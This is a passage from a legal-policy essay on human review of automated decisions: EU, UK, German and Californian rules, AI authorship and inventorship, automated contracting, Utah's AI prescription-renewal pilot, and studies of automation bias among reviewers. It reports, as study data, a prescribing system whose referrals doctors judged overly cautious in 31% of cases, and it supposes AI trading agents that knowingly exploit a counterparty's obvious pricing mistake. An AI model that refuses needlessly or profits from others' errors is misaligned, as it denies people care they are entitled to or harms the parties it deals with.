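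Part of the Commission's idea survived. In an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency explained that its second draft preserved the prohibition and its "rights-based nature", as several governments had demanded. But the preamble would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. Courts use preambles to interpret a law, so this could still help a lender. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favored a bolder reform, criticized the Council for trimming the law itself, expanding the preamble and leaving more of the interpretation to regulators.

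The third draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with the three exceptions and the right to human intervention. Governments then seem to have stopped disputing Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a note of 1 June, asked ambassadors for guidance on trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but not on automated decisions.

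The ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026. It probably leaves the right in Article 22 much as it was in the May draft, because the late changes concerned other matters. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes stronger protection for trade secrets and a planned report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that Germany had wanted an assessment of the effects first.

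The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. Ströbele Romero (2026) noted in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. Heads of government had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but meeting that deadline now looks impossible for this one. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in its 2018 form.

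### Britain, Germany and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed Article 22 more radically than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, in force since February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision by machine alone. It must still tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach still applies to health data and other sensitive information.

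The British Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. The safeguards cover any such decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether favourable or not, so a person who receives a grant can also ask for human review. The safeguards rely on people not complaining about decisions they are content with. That is usually the case, but some people who are unhappy with a decision don't complain either.

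Germany distinguishes instead between decisions that the law fully determines and those that leave the authority a choice. Since 2017, Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision fully automatically if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion means that the authority may choose between several lawful results. A margin of judgment means that courts largely accept the authority's assessment, for example of an examination answer.

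Tax law and social benefits law contain versions of this rule. Under section 155 of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess tax by machine alone unless there is reason for an official to deal with the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a field on the return meant for that purpose. Tax offices that select cases by risk must also send officials a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases, which helps catch mistakes in the taxpayer's favour. Section 31a of the social code's tenth book allows fully automated benefit decisions if nothing in the case calls for an official. The authority must also take account of important facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

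The German approach treats grants and refusals alike. A machine may refuse a benefit if the claimant's income is plainly too high, but under section 35a it may not make a discretionary decision, even one in the claimant's favour. The best justification for this is that a court can fully check a decision with only one right answer, whoever or whatever made it. But that is little help to a claimant who never goes to court. The one area where German law favours grants is insurance, where the Federal Data Protection Act lets an insurer decide a claim under an insurance contract automatically if it grants the claim.

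California has come closest to the graduated rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

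Read literally, one sentence of SB 1120 reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for such a professional, which could include approvals. But that sentence refers to an older provision that limits only who may deny or modify a request, so the better reading is that software can approve treatment by itself. The statute also covers delays and modifications, which makes it harder for a plan to refuse care by calling the refusal something else. A plan must normally decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, and sooner in urgent cases.

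### One housing benefit claim under each regime

Suppose a tenant claims €400 a month in housing benefit. In one version, the system grants the claim because her income is low enough. In the other, it counts the wages of a man at her address and refuses. As in the earlier example, he is only her brother on a short stay, but this time she mentioned him on the form. SB 1120 does not cover housing, so the last row of the table assumes that a legislature has adopted the same rule for housing benefit.

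| Regime | The system grants the claim | The system refuses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if no statute authorises automated decisions | An official must decide beforehand | An official must decide beforehand |
| GDPR, if a statute authorises them | No official, unless the statute requires one | An official appears when the statute requires one |
| UK Act of 2025 | No official, unless she asks for one | The refusal takes effect, and an official must step in if she asks |
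| German social code | No official, if nothing in the case calls for one | An official should deal with her statement about her brother; without it, possibly nobody until she objects |
| SB 1120's rule, applied to housing | No official | A qualified official must decide before any refusal, reduction or delay |

The GDPR alone would require an official even for the grant, which protects nobody in this case and uses up time that other claimants need. The authorising statute therefore does most of the work. The German social code is such a statute. (The May draft of the new Article 22 would leave all this as it is.)

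In Britain, an official reviews the tenant's case only after she has received the refusal and asked for a review. The official will probably clear up the misunderstanding about her brother quickly. But she has no benefit in the meantime, and if she assumes the computer is right and doesn't ask for a review, nobody will correct the mistake.

In Germany, her remark about her brother should mean that an official looks at the claim before the agency refuses it. But the statute refers to facts that the automatic procedure would not pick up, and in 2017 that meant almost anything a claimant wrote in her own words. A current AI system can read the remark and take it into account. As such systems improve, fewer cases will need an official under this provision, even though its wording stays the same. If the agency grants the claim by mistake and later wants the money back, it will generally need an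 official, because withdrawing a benefit of this kind involves discretion.

The Californian rule protects her best, because an official has to consider her case before she loses anything, whether or not she wrote about her brother or knows how to complain. It is also the most expensive rule for refusals, because the agency has to pay for a review of every one, including those of applicants who earn ten times the limit. A legislature could exempt refusals that follow from a figure the applicant supplied herself, but it would have to word the exemption carefully, because the system in this example also handled her case as a simple sum of wages.

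The answers change again if the tenant asks for a larger flat because she is ill and needs a carer at night. Her claim now includes health data, so the EU and British rules on sensitive information apply. Even an automatic grant might then require a statute or her explicit consent. That seems to disadvantage a sick tenant who wants quick approval, although the rules also protect her from an agency that feeds her medical records into a system without a proper legal basis for doing so.

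## The view that rights can arise with no human involved

Under a graduated rule, a machine may grant people's requests as long as nobody else loses by it. Some people would drop the human requirement altogether. An output's legal force would then depend on whether it is good, whether it is safe to rely on, and whether its owner has disclosed where it came from. It would not matter who had reviewed the output, or whether anyone had.

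On this view, human review is only a way to check whether an output is good, like a laboratory test or an audit. A molecule that kills malaria parasites works equally well if a program designed it. A tenant whose income is below the limit is entitled to housing benefit by statute, and an official who glances at her file adds nothing to that entitlement. Where another method works better, requiring human review makes people lose rights over outputs that had nothing wrong with them.

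### Abbott's case for machine inventors

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who organised Stephen Thaler's patent applications for DABUS, has argued for protecting machine-made inventions since 2016. He accepts that machines need no incentive but argues that the companies that build and run them do. He would therefore give the patent to the machine's owner and list the machine as the inventor. The listing would give the machine no rights, but it would keep the record accurate and stop people from taking credit for ideas they did not have. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott generalised this into a principle of "AI legal neutrality", under which the law would not treat an act differently because a machine performed it.

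The honesty argument is hard to answer, because an applicant under Abbott's scheme would lose nothing by naming the machine. The incentive argument is weaker, because a company that can generate a thousand promising molecules in an afternoon might claim them all. Abbott responds by proposing a stricter test of obviousness. He thinks that once ordinary skilled people routinely use inventive machines, examiners should ask what would be obvious to someone with that equipment. He acknowledges that in the long run almost nothing might qualify for a patent.

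If no human invented something, the law also needs a reason to give the rights in it to one person rather than another. Thaler has claimed DABUS's inventions because he owns DABUS. In Britain he relied on the old rule that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected the comparison in 2023 because that rule covers new physical property, and an invention isn't physical. A legislature would have to write a rule for deciding who gets the rights, as the British Parliament has already done for copyright.

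### Section 9(3)

Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts fifty years from the work's creation. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the view that, with a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. On this reading, the art director who typed "lighthouse in a storm" could have copyright in the picture in Britain, although she has none in the United States.

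The minister responsible for the 1988 bill described it as the world's first copyright legislation to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to invest in such systems with confidence. The government was also thinking of material such as weather maps and statistical data, which were valuable but did not clearly qualify for copyright.

Courts have rarely applied the section. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), a case about a video game of pool, the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, had made the necessary arrangements for the images on the screen, even though the player's shots determined which images appeared. By analogy, the company that built an image generator might have a better claim than its user. The question may not matter much in practice, because companies can leave any rights in the output to their users. OpenAI, for example, told the government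 that it does not claim copyright over generated outputs.

A more serious difficulty is that section 9(3) may not cover anything. It applies only to original works that have no human author. In 1988, English courts tested originality mainly by asking whether a work had taken skill and labour and was not a copy. They now ask whether it is the author's "own intellectual creation" and reflects the author's personal touch. A work that meets this test seems to have a human author, which takes it outside the section. The government thinks a court would probably avoid concluding that the section can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But the government admits that nobody knows what an original work without a human author would look like.

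In March 2026, the government proposed to repeal this protection unless evidence of its value emerges, after a consultation found little evidence that anyone relies on it. In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it. Works that people make with AI assistance would still qualify for copyright in the ordinary way. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament passes legislation to repeal it.

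Repealing section 9(3) would also leave copyright in some works that involve no human creativity. British law protects sound recordings and films for the benefit of whoever invested in them, and a recording of birdsong qualifies just as one of a string quartet does. If an AI system animated an AI-generated picture of a lighthouse, the film could have copyright even though the picture had none. Some respondents suggested a similar investor's right for all computer-generated works, most of them for between two and ten years. This would be more consistent than section 9(3) because it would not treat the investor as an author, but its supporters would still need evidence that anyone needs the incentive.

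### India's answer to Thaler

India's Copyright Act similarly defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". Thaler applied in India to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture in which American courts had refused him copyright, naming DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. According to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, the Copyright Office refused the application but held that a work generated by AI can be original. The application failed because Thaler would not change the named author.

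Thaler argued that he had designed and configured DABUS and trained it on his own photographs, thesaurus entries and English sentences, but that it had then produced the picture without a prompt or any intervention from him. The registrar accepted this account but concluded that Thaler was the "mastermind" and had caused the work to be created, because DABUS had not designed its own architecture, chosen its training or supplied its own inputs. Thaler also compared DABUS to companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. The registrar replied that no law gives DABUS that status.

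This decision comes close to the view that no human need be involved, since nobody had to choose, edit or approve the picture. But the registrar still found the necessary person in whoever built and trained the machine. That reasoning helps Thaler, who did both himself. It helps much less if someone types a line into a commercial generator, because the company did the things that made Thaler the mastermind. The decision is also only a registrar's, so an Indian court could take a different view.

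### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law stopped requiring human approval long ago. A driver who takes a ticket from a machine at a car park makes a contract, even though no employee knows she is there. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. Under the Act, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, can usually undo it if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she reports it promptly.

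Two programs can also trade by mistake, and in contract law the effect of a mistake often depends on what the other side knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make the trade.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a computer program to trade on it. In April 2017, after changing some login details, Quoine failed to update the software that supplied its exchange with outside prices. Most offers disappeared. The exchange's software then treated two customers who had traded with borrowed money as having too little collateral, and automatically bought ether for them. Almost the only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoins for one ether, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2 had programmed that price as a fallback for when it lacked market data. It received more than 3,000 bitcoins, then worth over $3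 million. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

A contract can fail if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. Neither program knew anything in the ordinary sense, so the majority looked at the person who had written B2C2's program. They asked whether, up to the time of the trades, he had known or expected that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and had meant to profit from that mistake. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own rules by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have realised there had been a mistake.

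The majority's test works fairly well for programs that only follow fixed rules, as these did. It is less suitable for current AI agents, which can detect that an absurd price is a mistake and accept it anyway. The person who set up such an agent may have foreseen none of this, and the majority's test would then let them keep the profit. Mance's approach works better here, although it makes contracts less certain for traders who rely on completed sales.

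In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions are attributed to the person who uses it to carry them out. The model law also offers a rule that bars the other party from relying on an action the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. Quoine's customers could have used such a rule, but they would still have had to show what B2C2 should have known, and when.

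### Attribution in place of approval

Under all these rules, a person or company is responsible for what the machine does without approving it. Whoever deploys the system benefits from its outputs and is bound by the bad ones. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied this idea to Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650.

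Attributing a machine's decision to its deployer therefore deals with much of the worry that nobody will answer for it. It also gives the deployer a reason to test the system, since the deployer is liable for its mistakes. But attribution works best between traders who chose to deal with each other and can price the risk. A housing benefit claimant has not chosen the agency's software. If the software wrongly refuses her claim, she already knows to complain about the agency, so attributing the refusal to it adds little. She needs some assurance that the system decides claims properly.

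### Utah's automated prescriptions

A trial in Utah is testing whether such assurance is possible in medicine. A prescription is a form of permission that a pharmacist needs to supply the drug. The law normally lets only licensed professionals write one, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew prescriptions there.

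The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The system may not change a dose, start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. The original list had about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood-pressure tablets and the blood thinner apixaban. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that several drugs have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

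A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system compares the label with pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy, which learns that an AI system issued it. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

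The agreement reduces the human check in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase, though limited to 250 patients, was still under way seven months after the launch, with a doctor approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

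Utah published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system referred the remaining 28% of patients to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. In the data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

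The 97% figure comes from a lenient test, in which a renewal passes if either doctor accepts it. If both had to accept it, the figure could be at most 91%. Utah set a stricter standard for a second trial, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, before the state relaxes the check. Doctronic's agreement with the state requires it to report how often doctors and its system agree, but sets no pass mark. Doctronic would not yet have passed by Legion's standard, although the state may count agreement differently in the two trials.

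The American College of Physicians objects that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that a system is safe to work alone. There are also too few cases to reveal rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250 cases and a 29% chance of seeing none in all 1,250. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. The absence of incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about errors that rare. The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

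In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. That reason will no longer apply once the first phase ends, so it justifies the trial as it stood in April but not the automated service the trial is meant to lead to.

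Attribution is also less clear than it first appears. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running the system and preserves the legal remedies of anyone it harms, but Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that the company's terms of service disclaim liability. The agreement also provides for a doctor to be the "named prescriber" on renewals. The state promises not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Once the check ends, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never seen it. It would be more honest to put the company's name on the prescription and make the company liable.

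Utah nevertheless went further in October 2026, when it announced three more trials. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes them as covering first prescriptions for acne, further refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they could eventually lead to treatment without human review. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, because no doctor has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

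### Approving the system in advance

The dispute with the medical board was partly about who should approve such a system before anyone uses it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on human oversight and finds them inadequate. To address the question of approval in public agencies, Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight.

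First, the agency must justify in writing its decision to use the algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a person checking each result. If the agency plans to have people check results, it must give evidence that they can do this effectively. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it may not start using the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved that justification.

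For housing benefit, the agency might have to publish how often the system had wrongly refused or wrongly paid past claimants. It would also have to show that caseworkers who see the system's recommendation decide better than those who don't. The public could then object before any family lost its benefit. Utah met part of the first stage, since medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan and suggested changes. It did not meet the second, because even the licensing board heard about the agreement too late to object.

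Green only partly supports the case for having no human involved. He says governments should not simply abandon human oversight and depend on autonomous algorithms. Under his proposal, a lack of evidence that human reviewers are effective can be a reason not to use the algorithm at all. But his two stages could also govern a system with no reviewers, if the agency could show that the system decides well without them.

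Prior approval also has weaknesses. A company may replace the model a month later with one the public never approved. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of this "scope creep" in Utah. A time limit helps, such as the twelve months with one possible extension in Doctronic's agreement, but requiring a new approval for every substantial change would help more. The public might also approve a system that treats an unpopular group badly. Even a fair system might decide 2% of claims wrongly, and those claimants would still need an appeal.

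### Checking a proof by machine

For some outputs, a machine can verify each individual result, which prior approval cannot do. The clearest recent example comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time for any method of solving 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*, at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

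OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*, which the hypothesis rules out. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

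Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. A mathematician who reads the proof afterwards may understand it better or find a simpler one, but her approval does not affect whether it is valid.

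People still have to check that the computer verified the right statement. If the Lean file defined 3-SAT or running time wrongly, the kernel could accept a flawless proof of something else. But the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so somebody can read them carefully instead of checking the proof.

A theorem gives nobody a legal right, but a contract could attach one to it. A sponsor could promise a prize to whoever first submitted a proof that Lean accepted, and the sponsor would then owe the money without anyone having to judge the entry.

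Few of the outcomes that people go to court over can be put in this form, though the arithmetic of a tax or benefit decision can. Denis Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official French family benefits calculator when they rewrote the rules in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. But no proof checker can establish whether the man at a tenant's address is her partner or her brother, or whether a taxpayer's illness is a good enough reason to cancel the interest he owes. A program can check the addition and the interest in an arbitral award, but it cannot determine which witness to believe or what the parties meant by "completion". A prescription system can compare a list of drugs against known interactions, but it relies on the patient to report that her stomach has been bleeding.

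The most important tests for inventions are empirical. A trial can show that a drug works, and a search can show whether somebody published it before, but whether it was obvious remains a matter of judgment. American copyright is even further from a formal test, because it does not depend on a picture's quality or anything else a program could find in the file. Two identical pictures of a lighthouse can have different legal status if an illustrator painted one and a machine generated the other.

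## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

When no program can prove that an output is correct, a rule requiring human review protects people only if reviewers notice mistakes. Most legislators assume that reviewers do. In his 2022 survey of 41 policies, Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can catch these mistakes. He proposed institutional oversight because he doubted that they could.

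Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen, most of which concern risk scores for American criminal courts and child protection agencies, stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must understand the system, consider information besides its output and be free to disagree with it.

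Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. London police officers checking facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended release, and so jailed more defendants. Explanations sometimes made people trust a system more even when it was wrong. Green thinks the task itself is awkward because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

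Green also finds that policies requiring human oversight make faulty systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that no human check could have made such a system fit for use.

This second finding depends on the first, because a reviewer who caught nearly every mistake would make a faulty system much safer. Green's evidence for the first finding mostly concerns risk scores and other tools that predate current AI systems. Newer experiments give a better idea of how well people review AI, but their results are hard to compare without a measure of what review achieves.

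### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 housing benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects half of the wrong decisions, which leaves 100. She also wrongly changes 2% of the 800 correct ones, which adds 16. After her review, 116 decisions are wrong, 42% fewer than before.

If the system had got only 20 claims wrong, the same caseworker would correct 10 of them. But she would also wrongly change about 20 of the 980 correct decisions, so the error rate would rise from 2% to 2.96%.

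In general, let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently if *e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this caseworker the threshold is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. As the system improves, the same reviewer becomes less useful and eventually does harm. At an error rate of 2%, she would have to spoil fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions to be of any use. (Someone who approves everything unread has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero. She adds no errors, but the agency pays her for nothing.)

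*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which GPT-5 took part in an experiment first run on 61 US federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law applied to a fictional car accident, and the experimenters varied details such as which side seemed more sympathetic. The judges made errors and GPT-5 made none, so a judge who overrode it could only have made the result worse. However, many real disputes lack the single correct answer that this experiment was designed to have.

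The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose a wrongful refusal does harm *R* and a wrongful grant does harm *G*. Someone who reviews refusals prevents harm *R* when she overturns a wrongful one and causes harm *G* when she overturns a correct one. If *e* now stands for the share of refusals that are wrong, reviewing them reduces harm only if *ecR* > (1 − *e*)*fG*. For a reviewer of grants, *R* and *G* are swapped.

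If wrongly losing a benefit is five times as bad as wrongly receiving one, the caseworker should review refusals once 0.8% of them are wrong, but grants only once about 17% are. Reviewing 1,000 refusals with 20 mistakes would raise the number of mistakes to about 30. But most of these would be wrongful grants, so the total harm would fall from the equivalent of 100 wrongful grants to about 70. This is a good argument for reviewing only refusals, but it depends on the ratio of five, and for patents a wrongful grant may well be worse than a wrongful refusal.

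Review also takes time. In an example where looking up a figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that checking every line saves time only if the error rate exceeds 4.5%. The reviewer in the paper's experiment was an AI model that tended to check either everything or nothing, and people may behave differently.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

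Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually study it by giving professionals some incorrect advice and counting how often they follow it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians who thought that a source supported the system's wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

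The published counts also allow a comparison with the system working alone, which is what matters for a law that adds a person to an AI's decision. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of these, the physician's initial answer was also wrong, and none of those answers became right. The physician's final answer was right in 31 of the 92, a catch rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where the system was right, the physician's final answer was wrong 67 times, a false override rate of about 10%. Physicians using the system made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 for the system alone. The system helped the physicians, but requiring their approval would have made its answers less accurate.

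That comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's, and some may have stuck to it out of pride. They also had no patient to examine.

Law students did better in the experiment closest to a decision about legal rights, which involved default judgments. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the other side has not responded. It lets a debt collector take part of somebody's wages, and in Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over debts respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 students to check such cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim was still within the time limit. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. A random half of the students saw an AI system's recommendations with links to the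 relevant lines in the file.

Students with the system were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and about a quarter faster. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They were also slightly more accurate than the system alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were too small to rule out chance. Unaided students were less accurate than the system on all seven, so a reviewer apparently doesn't have to be better than the system to be useful. It probably helped that the students could look up the date of the last payment in the file, whereas a doctor who doubts a diagnosis often has nothing as definite to check.

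Court staff have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment that staff had reviewed without AI. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, and the court had granted all six. The students' results may therefore poorly predict how an overloaded court would perform with the same system.

Two randomised trials tested whether doctors would catch planted errors. In one, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw warning signals about how reliable the recommendations were, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This suggests that the other doctors missed errors they could have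 caught.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial run in Pakistan in 2025, measured how much AI errors harmed doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received only unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, doctors still got about 62% of those right. But half of the recommendations in that group were wrong, far more than would be acceptable in practice, and people who rarely meet an error are probably less alert to it.

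For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate.

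The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory system they discriminated against them. They followed neither system closely, choosing an applicant with a clearly better grade from the system only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following the system's advice.

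Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. Those preferences influenced choices about equally with and without AI, so the fair system did not make people more biased, but reviewing its output did not remove their bias either. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that the EU should oversee the whole process, including the reviewers, rather than rely on individuals to correct the AI.

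Older medical studies found stronger deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% even among very experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *From model failure to system harm* summarises another study, of 457 clinicians, in which biased AI advice reduced accuracy by 11.3 points and explanations did not significantly protect against this.

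Judges seem to defer less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, finds that risk scores have at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions. It finds no sign of over-reliance and cites a study in which the scores' influence fell over time. These findings are reassuring about automation bias, but a judge who ignores a tool rejects its good advice along with the bad, so her catch rate and her false override rate in the formula are both high. Whether she reduces errors depends on whether she can tell good advice from bad, and her independence alone does not show that she can.

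### What has happened since the 2024 meta-analysis

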